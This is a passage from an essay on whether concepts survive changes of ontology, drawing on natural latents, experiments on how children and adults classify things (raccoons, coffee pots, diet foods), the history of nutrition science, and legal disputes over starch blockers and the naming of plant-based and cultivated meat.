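This explanation seems right about what most people do, since hardly anyone can state their wishes in terms of particles. But it doesn't explain why the old ontology still works. The result about microstates does, because if physical differences between coins don't affect how people can use them, a model that contains only coins will still lead to good decisions.

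The two accounts differ on unfamiliar cases, such as minds running on computers, thousands of copies of one person, or minds that merge until there is no boundary between them. If people had clear role definitions, they should be able to extend them to these cases, whereas if they are only keeping an old model in use, they should be at a loss, because that model assumes one person per body. Many people do find such cases baffling, which favours the second, simpler explanation. But the evidence is informal, and someone could have a clear definition of "person" and still find it hard to apply.

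There may be no satisfactory translation. Evolution put our everyday model together piecemeal, and several ways of translating its values into physics might be equally defensible. Someone who dislikes arbitrary choices in ethics might then reject all of them. But a robot that has to act still needs some procedure, because without one it may crash or do something worse.

### Concepts without a goal

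The groupings so far started from a goal. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for concepts that will translate between ontologies whatever the agents' goals. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains how the parts are related using *latent variables*, which are quantities in its model that it doesn't observe directly. Alice and Bob may use quite different ones. Alice wants to be sure that she could work out her latent variable from Bob's.

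Her variable, Λ, is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once we know Λ, learning about X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- *Redundancy*: we can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Temperature in a container of gas is their standard example. Two separate regions of the gas have the same temperature, so we can find it by measuring either one. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about the detailed state of one region by studying the other.

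Their theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that both agents' latent variables satisfy mediation. Alice can then guarantee that her variable, Λ, is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if Λ is a natural latent. The "if" part holds because Bob's variable must contain any information that X₁ and X₂ share. We can work out a natural latent from either part, so Λ is shared information, and we can work it out from Bob's variable too. The "only if" part holds because Bob is allowed to use X₁ itself, or X₂, as his latent variable. For Λ to be a function of his variable in both cases, Alice must be able to work it out from each part alone, which is redundancy.

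The theorem also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin with an unknown bias. Someone flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always agree, except when the coin is almost fair. The theorem implies that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first batch, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip.

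This might have helped de Blanc's agent with its goal about temperature, but the agent would have to choose X₁ and X₂ carefully. If they are the positions and speeds of atoms in two regions, a new physics without atoms won't predict them, and the theorem doesn't apply. The readings of two sets of thermometers at opposite ends of the room would be safer, since any new theory has to predict those. Some pairs of observables also have no natural latent, so an agent can't count on finding one.

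Even when there is a natural latent, the theorem shows only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents must still do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which natural latents. So the recognition problem remains, although Alice at least knows there is a translation to find.

Natural latents have an advantage when goals change. Suppose someone breaks a biscuit in half. A chemist can work out the recipe from either half, and once she knows it, she can learn little more about one half from the other. The recipe is roughly a natural latent, and it includes both energy and sugar. An agent that had remembered items A and B by their recipes rather than by energy alone could have switched to its new goal without losing 2.5 units. It could also have kept its old concept, because it could work out the energy from the recipe.

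But many goals depend on facts that can't be learned from a thing's parts. Who owns the biscuit, for example, doesn't affect the chemistry of either half. An agent that wants to eat only its own biscuits needs the concept of ownership, which it can't get from a natural latent over the two halves.

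## Raccoons, coffee pots and diet foods: experiments on how people classify

People classify the same biscuit by its recipe, its owner and the time of day they would eat it. Whether any of these classifications would survive a change in physics depends partly on how people make them. Philosophers such as Putnam relied on their own judgements about imaginary cases, but psychologists have put similar cases to children and to adults who aren't committed to a theory.

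### The raccoon and the coffee pot

The best-known experiments are in Keil's *Concepts, kinds, and cognitive development* (1989). Children heard stories in which doctors altered an animal or a household object until it looked like something else. JoVE's *Categories and inductive inferences*, a video demonstration of the method, includes typical examples. In one story, doctors shave off some of a raccoon's fur, dye the rest black, bleach a white stripe down its back and implant a sack of something smelly. In another, they cut the handle and spout off a coffee pot, seal the top, attach a stick, cut a window in the side and fill the pot with bird food. The child sees a picture of the result and has to say whether it is a skunk or a raccoon, or a bird feeder or a coffee pot. If the child answers "coffee-feeder", the experimenter asks the child to choose one of the two ordinary names.

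Keil scored the answers from 1 to 3. A score of 1 meant that the child thought the thing had become something else, 2 that the child couldn't decide, and 3 that the child thought it was still what it had been. In *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects*, Asplin (1998) estimated the average scores from Keil's graphs. For living things, the average rose from 1.75 in kindergarten to 2.8 among children nearly ten years old. For artifacts, it stayed between 1.2 and 1.4. Children of every age mostly agreed that the coffee pot had become a bird feeder, but only the older ones were confident that the striped, smelly animal was still a raccoon. When the disguise was simpler, younger children could see through it too. Three-year-olds understood that an animal wearing a costume was still the same kind of animal, although two-year-olds did not.

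These results suggest that older children tie an animal's identity to something inside it and an artifact's identity to what it does. If so, different events would change how people classify the two. Biologists could persuade people that some animals had never been raccoons by finding that they had the organs and ancestry of another species. No discovery about the metal in a bird feeder would persuade people that it had never been a bird feeder, but someone could turn it into something else by cutting it up and reshaping it for another use.

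Asplin repeated the experiment with fifteen seven-year-olds, fifteen ten-year-olds and fifteen adults. Her interviewer didn't know the hypothesis and followed a fixed script, whereas Keil's interviewers had challenged children's answers and had often told them what kind of babies the altered animal would have. The table gives the average scores. Those for Asplin's study are based on first answers about familiar natural things.

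| Study | Average age | Natural things | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keil | 5 years 8 months | 1.75 | 1.4 |
| Keil | 7 years 6 months | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Keil | 9 years 9 months | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Asplin | 7 years 2 months | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Asplin | 10 years 2 months | 1.35 | 1.02 |
| Asplin | Adults | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Older participants again treated animals and artifacts differently, but even the adults usually said that the animal had become something else. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone past nine believes a raccoon remains a raccoon. Asplin suspected that Keil's interviewers had made children think harder and might also have led them to the expected answer.

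Her participants were more conservative about offspring. When asked what babies the animal would have, the adults averaged 2.27. Eight people consistently said that the animal had changed kind but would have babies of its old kind. A zookeeper breeding raccoons could still rely on these people's predictions about offspring, even though they would call the animal by the wrong name.

Researchers have found similar beliefs outside the United States. In *Essentialism and folkbiology*, Sousa, Atran and Medin (2002) asked children and adults in Brazil about a baby animal that grows up among another species. The participants mostly expected it to turn out like its birth parents. But in *Supernatural beliefs, natural kinds, and conceptual structure*, Walker (1992) reported that Yoruba adults in Nigeria were more willing to accept that an animal had changed kind when the story involved a ritual.

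### What makes a boat a boat

The coffee pot story can't show that function decides what an artifact is, because the doctors change the pot's shape as well as its use. A child who calls it a bird feeder may think that it looks like one. The reasons Asplin's participants gave don't settle the question either. A third of her stories were about artifacts, yet only 20 of the 640 reasons mentioned what something was for. Most of the reasons described how the thing looked.

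Malt and Johnson (1992), in *Do artifact concepts have cores?*, separated function from appearance by describing unusual objects to people. Some objects had the usual function of a familiar artifact but very unusual physical features. For example, people tended to deny that a rubber sphere pulled by a team of dolphins was a boat, even though it carried people across water. Other objects had the usual features but an unusual function, and people often accepted the familiar name. Having the usual function was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for an object to be called by that name.

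Bloom (1996) replied in *Intention, history, and artifact concepts* that the maker's intention determines what kind of thing an artifact is. On his account, a thing is a boat if someone successfully made it with the intention that it belong to the same kind as existing boats. People can't observe intentions, so they infer them from an object's shape and use. A rubber ball pulled by dolphins doesn't look like someone's attempt to build a boat. A sunken boat is still a boat because its builder's intention hasn't changed. The account also fits the coffee pot, which the doctors remade with a new intention.

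Some evidence supports Bloom. In *Developmental changes within the core of artifact concepts*, Matan and Carey (2001) described objects that someone had made for one purpose and someone else used for another. Adults and six-year-olds usually named the object by its original purpose, but four-year-olds did this much less often. In *Artifacts and Original Intent*, Barrett, Laurence and Margolis (2008) reported a similar preference among the Shuar of the Ecuadorian Amazon. But Malt and Sloman (2007), in *Category essence or essentially pragmatic?*, found that the maker's intention alone did not determine which names people would accept.

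Bloom's account also doesn't explain what made the first boat a boat, only how new boats join the existing ones. Still, it seems to describe many ordinary names better than function does, which matters for the argument about robustness. If "boat" depends on what the builder intended, it should survive a revision of physics, because the builder's intention did not concern atoms. It should also survive many changes of purpose. Most people would still call a disused ferry a boat after a family had made it their home.

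"Something to live in" is a different sort of concept, because the ferry began to fit it when the family moved in, although nobody had built the ferry as a home. A person who wants shelter needs this second sort of concept, and experiments on artifact names may reveal little about it.

### Foods to eat on a diet

Lawrence Barsalou studied such concepts in *Ad hoc categories* (1983). He defined an ad hoc category as one that people rarely think about and that cuts across the clusters of features found in nature. Birds form a natural cluster because they share wings, feathers and nests. Children, dogs and stereos share few features, but they can all belong to the ad hoc category of things to save from a burning house.

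He wanted to know whether people treat such a category as a mere list or think that some members are better examples than others, as a chair is a better example of furniture than a bookcase. Twelve students read short stories that each set up a goal. In one, a man in Las Vegas has double-crossed the Mafia. Given six possible ways for him to escape being killed, the students circled those that belonged to the category and ranked all six from best to worst. Agreement between the students' rankings averaged 0.87 across eight categories, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement).

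Barsalou then compared nine ad hoc categories with nine ordinary ones, such as fruit and furniture. Twelve students rated from 1 to 7 how typical each item was of its category. They agreed about as well on the ad hoc categories (0.56) as on the ordinary ones (0.50). But when twenty other students each named four examples of every category, they gave an average of 37 different answers for an ad hoc category and only 20 for an ordinary one. Students had no stock of examples in memory for "things that can fall on your head", but could still judge how well an item fitted the category.

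People can use a purpose to judge things they have never grouped together before. They need this ability to apply a role concept to unfamiliar realizers. However, the students judged familiar items, and none of the experiments included an object whose workings they did not understand.

Typicality ratings also need careful interpretation, because a poor example of a category can still be a full member. Asplin describes an earlier experiment in which people rated 3 a better example of an odd number than 447, yet all of them said it made no sense to ask to what degree 447 was an odd number. Barsalou likewise found that typicality varied within strictly defined categories, such as "things that can float".

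In a later study, *Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure* (1985), Barsalou investigated what makes an item typical. He compared three possible influences:

- *Resemblance*: how similar the item is, on average, to the category's other members.
- *Closeness to an ideal*: how far the item has the feature that would best serve the goal, such as having no calories in the case of foods to eat on a diet.
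- *Frequency*: how often people have met the item as a member of that category.

For ordinary categories, resemblance influenced typicality most, though ideals mattered too. For goal-derived categories, ideals and frequency both predicted typicality, but resemblance did not independently predict it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that few diet foods meet the ideal of having no calories, but people still judge a food by how close it comes to that ideal.

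Barsalou also showed that a category's structure can change with context, which is some experimental evidence for goal reframing. A dieter who switches from losing weight to gaining muscle may still have a category of foods to eat on a diet, but the best examples will no longer be the ones with the fewest calories. She can make the switch without learning anything about food.

However, people might prefer extreme examples for a reason unrelated to goals. In *How Goals Shape Category Acquisition*, Davis and Love taught people artificial categories and found that extreme members again came to seem the most typical. Their simulations suggested that a simple learning process could produce this effect by exaggerating whatever sets one category apart from another. If so, people's preference for celery over bread as an example of a diet food could come partly from contrasting diet foods with fattening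 ones. To show that a goal is responsible, an experimenter has to change the goal and see whether the typicality ranking changes too.

Barsalou extended his account in a 1991 chapter, *Deriving categories to achieve goals*. Someone planning a holiday starts with an outline of the plan's requirements, such as a destination, and adds conditions. A person in Glasgow might want somewhere she can reach by train, with as few changes as possible. She then chooses from the category of destinations that those conditions define. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains "food" in the same way. The category groups apples, salmon and baked goods because they are edible, nutritious and tasty, and people use it so often that it has its own word. "Buyer" and "payment" are similar. An everyday noun can therefore depend on a purpose as much as a phrase like "things to pack in a suitcase" does.

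### Bagels by type and by occasion

Ross and Murphy (1999), in *Food for thought*, found that people classify foods both by what they are and by when they eat them. When asked what categories a food belonged to, people named types, such as breads or meats, and occasions, such as breakfast or snacks. A bagel, for example, is both a bread and a breakfast food. When people sorted foods into groups without further instructions, they relied mainly on type, but occasion also had some influence.

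The two classifications supported different predictions. If people learned that a food contained a certain chemical, they expected to find it in other foods of the same type. If they learned that a food was eaten at a certain sort of event, they were more inclined to expect this of other foods eaten on the same occasions. Kim's worry that functional kinds are poor guides to their members therefore needs a qualification, because "breakfast food" is useful for predicting what a guest will expect at breakfast even though it is a poor guide to chemistry.

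Keeping both classifications also lets people rely on one when the other becomes less useful. If chemists revised their account of what bread contains, people would have to reconsider some predictions based on type, but they could plan breakfast as before. If everyone stopped eating breakfast, classifying bread as a breakfast food would no longer help with planning, but the predictions based on type would be unaffected.

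### Water, trees and bees

The raccoon experiments and the Kripke–Putnam account of "water" both suggest that natural kinds depend on what things have inside them. In *Water Is Not H₂O*, Malt (1994) tested a simple version of this idea by asking people to estimate how much H₂O various liquids contained. They thought that tea was about 91 per cent H₂O and swamp water only about 69 per cent, yet they called only the swamp water "water". A liquid's source, location and use also helped to explain what people called it.

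Malt's results show that what a liquid is used for affects whether people call it "water", the standard example of a natural-kind word. But they don't refute Kripke and Putnam, because someone can refuse to call tea water and still believe that the water in it is H₂O. The word "tea" is also more informative, so a host who offered a guest water and poured tea would mislead her.

Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2020) tested the Twin Earth case in *Water is and is not H₂O*. People tended to think that the liquid XYZ was water in one sense but not in another, whereas Putnam held that it simply isn't water. If they are right, the word "water" already has one sense that could survive the discovery that lakes contain something other than H₂O, and another that might not.

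Purposes can also influence which natural things seem typical. Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000), in *Tall is typical*, found that tree experts judged how typical a tree was partly by an ideal of height, not by how much it resembled other trees. Orenstein (2026), in *Rethinking how our brains use categories to make sense of the world*, reports a more radical view, on which even the category "dog" arises from a person's needs and learned plans of action, such as running away or petting. This is a theory about how the brain forms categories from moment to moment, so it doesn't imply that an animal stops being a dog when a person's needs or plans change.

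David Rose and Shaun Nichols argue that people take natural kinds themselves to have purposes. In *Teleological Essentialism* (2019), they adapted earlier experiments like Keil's, using stories in which an animal's appearance or insides changed. They varied whether the animal still did what people regard as its purpose, such as making honey for a bee. People were more likely to say it was still the same kind of animal if it did. In *Teleological Essentialism: Generalized* (2020), they reported similar results for artifacts and nonliving natural things.

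Neufeld (2021) offered another explanation in *Against Teleological Essentialism*. People may think that being a bee depends on having a bee's biological nature, and treat making honey as evidence of that nature, much as a doctor treats a rash as evidence of measles. An animal that still makes honey after an operation presumably still has some of what causes bees to make it. This explanation seems at least as good, because people rarely suppose that an operation in a story removed every hidden cause of an animal's behaviour.

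Even if Rose and Nichols are right, a purpose that people attribute to bees is different from a purpose that people have. A beekeeper who switches from producing honey to producing wax has changed her own goal, and by their account she has no reason to stop calling her insects bees. Their account would instead make the classification vulnerable to a change of belief, because someone who came to think that evolution gives animals no purposes would need another reason for counting an animal as a bee.

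### Changing the animal and changing the theory

In a scientific revolution, people's understanding of biology changes while the animals stay the same. Keil's stories about discoveries came closer to this than the story of the raccoon's operation, in which the animal itself changes. In one discovery story, scientists find that animals that look and behave like horses have the insides, parents and babies of cows. Kindergarten children mostly still called them horses, whereas older children increasingly called them cows. Children of all ages still called a key a key after learning that it was made of melted-down pennies.

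These answers match the predictions for gold and mousetraps, but the stories require only a small change to the listener's ontology. She already has classes for horses and cows, so she only has to move some animals from one to the other. She doesn't have to accept that there are no species, or that animals have no insides. An agent like de Blanc's, which loses the concept of an atom, has no existing class to which it can move the things it classed as atoms.

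Children do go through something closer to a change of theory as they grow up. Johnson and Carey (1998), in *Knowledge enrichment and conceptual change in folkbiology*, describe people as having intuitive theories, which determine what kinds of things they assume exist. Between kindergarten and the age of ten, children learn a lot of biology, and their verdicts on the altered raccoon reverse while their verdicts on the coffee pot stay the same. This isn't a fair test of whether role concepts survive a change of theory better, because biology has no bearing on coffee pots and so gave the children no reason to reclassify them. The experiments also compared children of different ages instead of following the same children. A fairer test would question the same children before and after they revised their ideas about matter, which apply to both gold and coffee pots.

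Adults' judgments about past changes in theory are also unstable. In *Ambiguous Reference*, Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon (2016) told people about the catoblepas, a beast that medieval writers described inaccurately from reports of wildebeest. People tended to agree in one setting that catoblepas do not exist, and in another that catoblepas are wildebeest. Philosophers divided in much the same way over whether "ether" had referred to the electromagnetic field. A person's answer to a single story may therefore reflect only one of several ways they are willing to use a word.

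People facing a real change of theory can also ask experts, hear objections and take years to decide, and they may have something to lose. Suppose physiologists concluded that calories were a mistake and that something else in food explained why people gain weight. A dieter would have to decide whether her ideal had been eating few calories or keeping her weight down. We could not tell from her rankings in Barsalou's experiment which ideal she would keep, because while she believes in calories, she expects the same foods to suit both.

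## Food: one purpose, then several

Physiologists still believe in calories, but they have abandoned other theories of food that were once just as well established. Galen, a Greek physician in second-century Rome, taught that the body turns food into four fluids, or humours: blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile. He classed foods as heating or cooling and as moistening or drying, and his followers chose diets to correct the balance of a patient's humours. They might give a man with a fever barley water, which they classed as cooling. The theory was based on the belief that everything consists of earth, air, fire and water, and doctors in Europe and the Islamic world taught versions of it for well over a thousand years. Scientists no longer accept those four elements or black bile, so the concept of food has already been through a change of ontology.

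### From humours to vitamins

In the 1780s Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace measured how much ice a guinea pig's body heat melted, and concluded that breathing is a slow form of burning, which meant that food could be a kind of fuel. In 1816 François Magendie fed dogs nothing but sugar and water. They died after about a month, and he concluded that animals also need food that contains nitrogen. Chemists later distinguished proteins, which contain nitrogen, from fats and carbohydrates, which don't. Justus von Liebig claimed in 1842 that muscles get their power from protein, and that fat and carbohydrate only keep the body warm.

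Adolf Fick and Johannes Wislicenus tested Liebig's claim in 1865 by climbing 1,956 metres up a Swiss mountain on a diet without protein. Fick weighed about 66 kilograms, so raising his body that far took 66 × 9.81 × 1,956 joules, or about 300 kilocalories. The nitrogen in his urine indicated that he had broken down about 37 grams of protein, which could have supplied only about 150 kilocalories. The rest of the energy must have come from fat and carbohydrate.

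In the 1890s Wilbur Atwater and Edward Rosa built a sealed chamber in Connecticut where a volunteer could live for days while they measured the heat he gave off. The heat closely matched the energy his body got from food. Atwater could now rate any food by its energy, at roughly 4 kilocalories per gram of protein or carbohydrate and 9 per gram of fat. By this standard leafy vegetables offered little for their price, and he discouraged poor families from spending much on them.

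Meanwhile Christiaan Eijkman, a Dutch doctor in Java, noticed that chickens fed on polished white rice developed weak legs, much like people with the disease beriberi, and recovered when they ate rice with its bran. He suspected a poison in the white rice. His successor Gerrit Grijns proposed in 1901 that the chickens lacked something in the bran. In Cambridge, Frederick Gowland Hopkins fed young rats on purified protein, fat, carbohydrate and minerals, and they stopped growing. Rats that also got a little milk grew well, even though the milk added hardly any energy. In 1926 chemists isolated the substance in the bran, now called thiamine or vitamin B1.

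Through all of this, people kept eating much the same things. Galen wrote about bread, barley, lentils, eggs, cheese, fish, pork and olive oil, which are all still food. The main change was in advice about how much of each to eat. Galen distrusted most fresh fruit and blamed it for illnesses in his youth, whereas doctors now recommend it. Leafy vegetables turned out to be worth buying for their vitamins. White rice is still food, but we now know it has too little thiamine to live on alone.

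New knowledge did move some things across the boundary. In the 1690s Eberhard Gockel, a doctor in Ulm, traced an outbreak of severe colic to wine sweetened with a lead compound. People in central and eastern Europe used to eat the brown roll-rim, a mushroom that can cause the immune system to destroy the body's own red blood cells. It may do this only after years of harmless meals, and it killed the German mushroom expert Julius Schäffer in 1944.

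Anyone can tell within minutes that bread relieves hunger, but lead, the roll-rim and a lack of thiamine do their harm slowly or rarely, so people could miss the connection for generations. The old judgments therefore lasted where people had already seen the effects of eating something, and where they hadn't, people corrected them in light of new theory. The purpose of eating stayed the same. People gave up the roll-rim because they still wanted their food to keep them alive. If they had defined food as whatever replenishes the four humours, we would now have to say that nothing is food, because the humours don't exist.

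The dispute over whether alcohol is a food was harder to settle by experiment, because the two sides also disagreed about what food is supposed to do. In 1899 Atwater reported that the body burns nearly all the alcohol in a moderate dose and gets energy from it. American temperance campaigners, who had got schools to teach that alcohol was a poison and not a food, attacked him. More measurements might have settled how much energy alcohol provides, but someone could accept Atwater's figures and still deny that an intoxicating drink nourishes anybody.

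### Starch blockers in court

A similar disagreement reached the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit in *Nutrilab, Inc. v. Schweiker* (1983), where manufacturers claimed that starch blockers, which were pills for avoiding nourishment, were food. The pills contained a protein from raw kidney beans, which was supposed to disable an enzyme that digests starch so that the starch in a meal would pass through the body without adding calories. In July 1982 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classed the pills as drugs and asked for them to be taken off the market until it had approved them. The makers sued the next day. By August the FDA had received 75 reports of ill effects, such as vomiting and stomach pain.

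Congress had defined food as "articles used for food or drink for man or other animals", along with chewing gum and the components of such articles. This definition is circular, because one has to know what food is to know what people use for food. The case still depended on it, because in 1938 Congress had extended the definition of a drug to articles "(other than food)" intended to affect the structure or functions of the body. Congress wanted to regulate slimming remedies, which had escaped the earlier definition because obesity did not count as a disease. Bread also affects the body, so without the exception for food it would be a drug.

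The judges rejected several ways of making the definition less circular. The makers had pointed out that kidney beans are food, but the court replied that penicillin and caffeine also come from food without being food. The judges also rejected chemical composition as a test, since insulin, human hair and the influenza virus all contain or consist of protein. The manufacturer's intention couldn't decide the matter either. A company had argued that its bad eggs were not adulterated food because it didn't intend anyone to eat them, but a court had rejected this because someone might sell the eggs as food anyway.

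The appeals court concluded that people ordinarily use food "primarily for taste, aroma, or nutritive value". The trial judge in *Nutrilab, Inc. v. Schweiker* (1982) had required that food be used *solely* for these purposes. The appeals court found this too strict because people sometimes drink coffee or prune juice for other reasons. Starch blockers failed even the looser test because people took them to stop digestion, and the court upheld the ruling that they were drugs. In *American Health Products Co., Inc. v. Hayes* (1983), the US District Court for the Southern District of New York also held that starch blockers were not food.

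So far the role definition worked well, giving a clear answer about an unfamiliar product whose origin and chemistry were no guide. The answer didn't depend on whether the pills worked, because the court had asked what people took them for. A clinical trial published in 1982 found that they didn't noticeably reduce the calories people absorbed from a starchy meal.

The rest of the meal is harder to classify. Suppose a dieter takes a starch blocker with a plate of pasta because she wants to enjoy the pasta without absorbing it. If food were whatever nourishes, a perfect starch blocker would mean her pasta wasn't food. The court's test avoids this by accepting either taste or nourishment. For most of history people had little need to choose between the two, as the dieter does, because most things that tasted good also nourished.

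The test also depends on what most people want. If nearly everyone came to drink coffee only to stay awake, coffee would no longer pass, although neither the drink nor anyone's knowledge of it had changed. Legislators can also redraw the categories. New Hope Network (2008), a trade publisher, pointed out that the FDA only had to show that starch blockers weren't food, because the only other category was drugs. It thought the FDA would find the case harder to win under the dietary supplement law that Congress passed in 1994.

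### Sweetness without food value

Saccharin, discovered in 1879, separated taste from nourishment long before starch blockers did. Harvey Wiley, who led enforcement of America's first national food law, told President Theodore Roosevelt around 1908 that people who ate corn sweetened with saccharin were being defrauded, because they thought they were eating sugar but got something with no food value. Wiley also believed that saccharin was harmful. Roosevelt, whose doctor prescribed it for him, replied that anyone who thought it was harmful was an idiot.

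Toxicologists could investigate whether saccharin was harmful, but the disagreement about its food value wasn't factual, because both men knew that it supplied no energy. Wiley considered it a worthless substitute for sugar for the same reason that someone trying to lose weight would buy it. A dieter who starts to prefer the sweetener with fewer calories reverses one standard for judging food but keeps another, since she still wants her coffee to taste sweet.

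Olestra, a fat substitute that the FDA approved for use in snacks in 1996, shows how much the classification depends on taste. It cooks and tastes like fat, but the body can't digest it. Starch blockers were meant to stop the body from digesting starch, so a dieter might buy either product for the same reason. Yet olestra is a food additive, while starch blockers were drugs. People eat crisps fried in olestra because they like the taste, which was not why anyone took starch blockers.

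### Are ultra-processed products food?

Some critics of the modern diet want to narrow the concept of food. In 2009 the Brazilian nutrition researcher Carlos Monteiro proposed classifying foods by how manufacturers process them. The most heavily processed, which he called *ultra-processed* products, are industrial formulations made largely from substances extracted from food, often with flavourings, colours or emulsifiers. They include fizzy drinks, packaged snacks and many ready meals. The journalist Michael Pollan had already called such products "edible foodlike substances", and others say outright that they are not food.

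The best evidence for treating them differently comes from an experiment that Kevin Hall and colleagues published in 2019. Twenty adults lived in a research hospital for four weeks. They spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on a minimally processed one, and could eat as much as they liked. The researchers matched the meals they offered for calories, sugar, fat and fibre. People still ate about 500 more kilocalories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained almost a kilogram.

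This is a good reason to eat less of these products, but not to deny that they are food. People eat them for taste and get energy from them, so they pass the court's test. The class also includes infant formula, on which many babies depend. Aid workers treat severely malnourished children with a factory-made paste of peanuts, milk powder, sugar, oil and added vitamins. It would be a terrible mistake for a mother to refuse it for her starving child because of how it was made.

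The critics could answer that food should nourish people without leading them to eat too much. Hall's result would then be evidence that ultra-processed products fill this more demanding role badly. But most people began to demand this only when they had plenty to eat, and 500 extra kilocalories a day would help someone short of food. The experiment provided a new fact, which counts against the products because what people want from food has changed. "Bad food" describes the result more clearly than "not food", because it leaves open who would be better off without the products.

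### More than a package of nutrients

Governments have raised the standard in a different way. The 1966 International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises a right to adequate food. At the 1996 World Food Summit, governments asked for a better definition. In *General Comment 12* (1999), the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights said that the right should not be equated with "a minimum package of calories, proteins and other specific nutrients".

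The committee described several parts of the right. People need enough food of sufficient quality to meet their dietary needs, which vary with age, sex and occupation. The food must be free from harmful substances and acceptable within their culture. People must be able to reach it and afford it without giving up other basic needs, and later generations must be able to do the same. The committee observed that more than 840 million people were chronically hungry, mainly because they lacked access to food, often due to poverty, and not because the world had too little food.

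Some of these requirements owe much to scientific discoveries. Without research on vitamins, a government might have thought that enough calories and protein would do. The requirement of cultural acceptability is based instead on the values people attach to food apart from its nutrients, which the committee asked governments to consider. A relief agency that gave tinned pork to observant Muslims might meet every nutritional target and still fail them. Neither chemical analysis nor further discoveries about pork would reveal the problem.

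The committee kept the narrower purpose as part of the wider one. Every state must at least ensure that people have the minimum essential food to be free from hunger, even in a natural disaster. This seems a sensible way to enlarge a goal, because an official who has learned only the old definition can still prevent a famine, although she would be wrong to conclude that she had done everything the treaty requires. The committee also added its new requirements to the meaning of "adequate" and left the meaning of "food" unchanged, so the tinned pork still counts as food.

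### What "meat" is for

People are arguing about the word "meat" itself. In Old English it meant food of any kind, as it still does in the phrase "meat and drink", but it later narrowed to the flesh of animals. Until recently there was little reason to ask whether a piece of chicken was meat because of how it tasted, what it was made of or where it came from. Makers of plant-based substitutes now imitate the taste and texture of meat with different ingredients. Makers of cultivated meat, also called cultured or lab-grown meat, use animal cells rather than whole animals. Fox 7 Austin's *Challenge to Texas lab-grown meat ban can move forward, federal judge says* (2026) explains that they take cells from a living animal, a fertilised egg or a storage bank, grow them in steel tanks on water, sugar, fats and vitamins, and shape the result into cutlets or nuggets.

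Which products count as chicken then depends on a person's reason for asking.

| Who is asking | Cultivated chicken | Plant-based chicken |
|---|---|---|
| A cook who wants something that fries and tastes like chicken | Suitable if it does | Suitable if it does |
| A diner with an allergy to chicken meat | Probably unsafe | Safe, unless she is allergic to its ingredients |
| A vegetarian who objects to slaughter | Perhaps acceptable | Acceptable |
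| A farmer who sells chickens | A competitor | A competitor |

All four could agree on every fact about the products, but a new fact might still change one of their answers. If the vegetarian learned that the cells had grown in a liquid containing blood serum from slaughtered calves, she would probably refuse the cultivated chicken, even though her goal had not changed.

The head of Upside Foods, which grows chicken cells, calls his product "real meat", while the Texas agriculture commissioner wants "real beef from real ranchers". Each can point to something that people have always associated with meat. Cell culture forced a choice between these associations, much as Benzer's experiments did for the gene, but it didn't determine which one to choose.

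### Naming rules in Europe

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar question about dairy products in 2017. A German association had sued the company TofuTown for selling vegan products under names such as "Tofubutter" and "Veggie Cheese". EU law defined milk as the normal secretion of the mammary glands and reserved words such as "butter", "cheese" and "cream" for products made from it. TofuTown replied that consumers now understood these words differently, and that it always added a word showing that the product came from plants. The court ruled that plant products could not use the reserved words, even with such additions, unless the name was on an official list of exceptions. That list exempted some traditional names, such as coconut milk and peanut butter, from the definition based on origin, but it did not include soya milk.

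TofuTown also complained that makers of meat substitutes faced no such restriction. The court answered that these were different products under different rules. In 2024 it held, in a case brought by the association Protéines France, that a member state could not ban customary meat names for plant-based foods when no law had defined those names. NOVA Consumer Lab's *The Naming of Meat Alternatives under EU Food Law* describes how EU legislators responded by reserving some of the names.

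The *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) defines meat as "the edible parts of an animal". It reserves the word "meat" and 31 others, among them "chicken", "steak", "bacon" and "liver", and excludes food grown from cell cultures. Without that exclusion, someone could argue that cells taken from a chicken and multiplied in a tank are still parts of an animal. The naming rules apply from 19 August 2029, and producers may sell older stock until 19 August 2032 at the latest. As NOVA Consumer Lab notes, the EU has not yet authorised any cultivated food for sale. The EU also has no equivalent ban for imitation fish.

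Legislators gave two kinds of reason for the change. One was that consumers should know what they are buying, including its nutritional content. Researchers can test part of this claim by finding out whether shoppers mistake a soya steak for beef. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *EU confusingly bans some "meaty" names for plant-based foods* (2026), called the claim of confusion nonsense and said around 70 per cent of consumers agreed with such names. The other was to support livestock farmers. Céline Imart, the member of the European Parliament who proposed the restrictions, told FarmingUK, in *EU bans 'steak' and 'bacon' labels on vegan and vegetarian products*, that they protected farmers' products from "a form of unfair competition".

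The second reason explains the law better. Legal 500's *Meat Substitutes In Your Product Range?* (2026) points out that producers may not use a reserved name even if consumers clearly understand that the product is plant-based. A law intended only to prevent confusion would then have allowed "soya steak". According to The Straits Times' *EU to ban plant-based 'steaks' and 'bacon'*, consumption of plant-based substitutes in the EU has grown fivefold since 2011. Although nobody had discovered anything new about steak, its producers had more competitors.

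### State bans in the United States

Several American states have gone further and banned cultivated meat. Florida was the first, in 2024. WLRN's *Appeals court upholds Florida's ban on lab-grown meat* (2026) reports that Alabama, Indiana, Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska and Texas followed, although the Texas ban lasts only two years from September 2025. A ban on sales doesn't depend on the product's name, so Florida could accept that Upside's product was chicken in every sense and still prohibit it.

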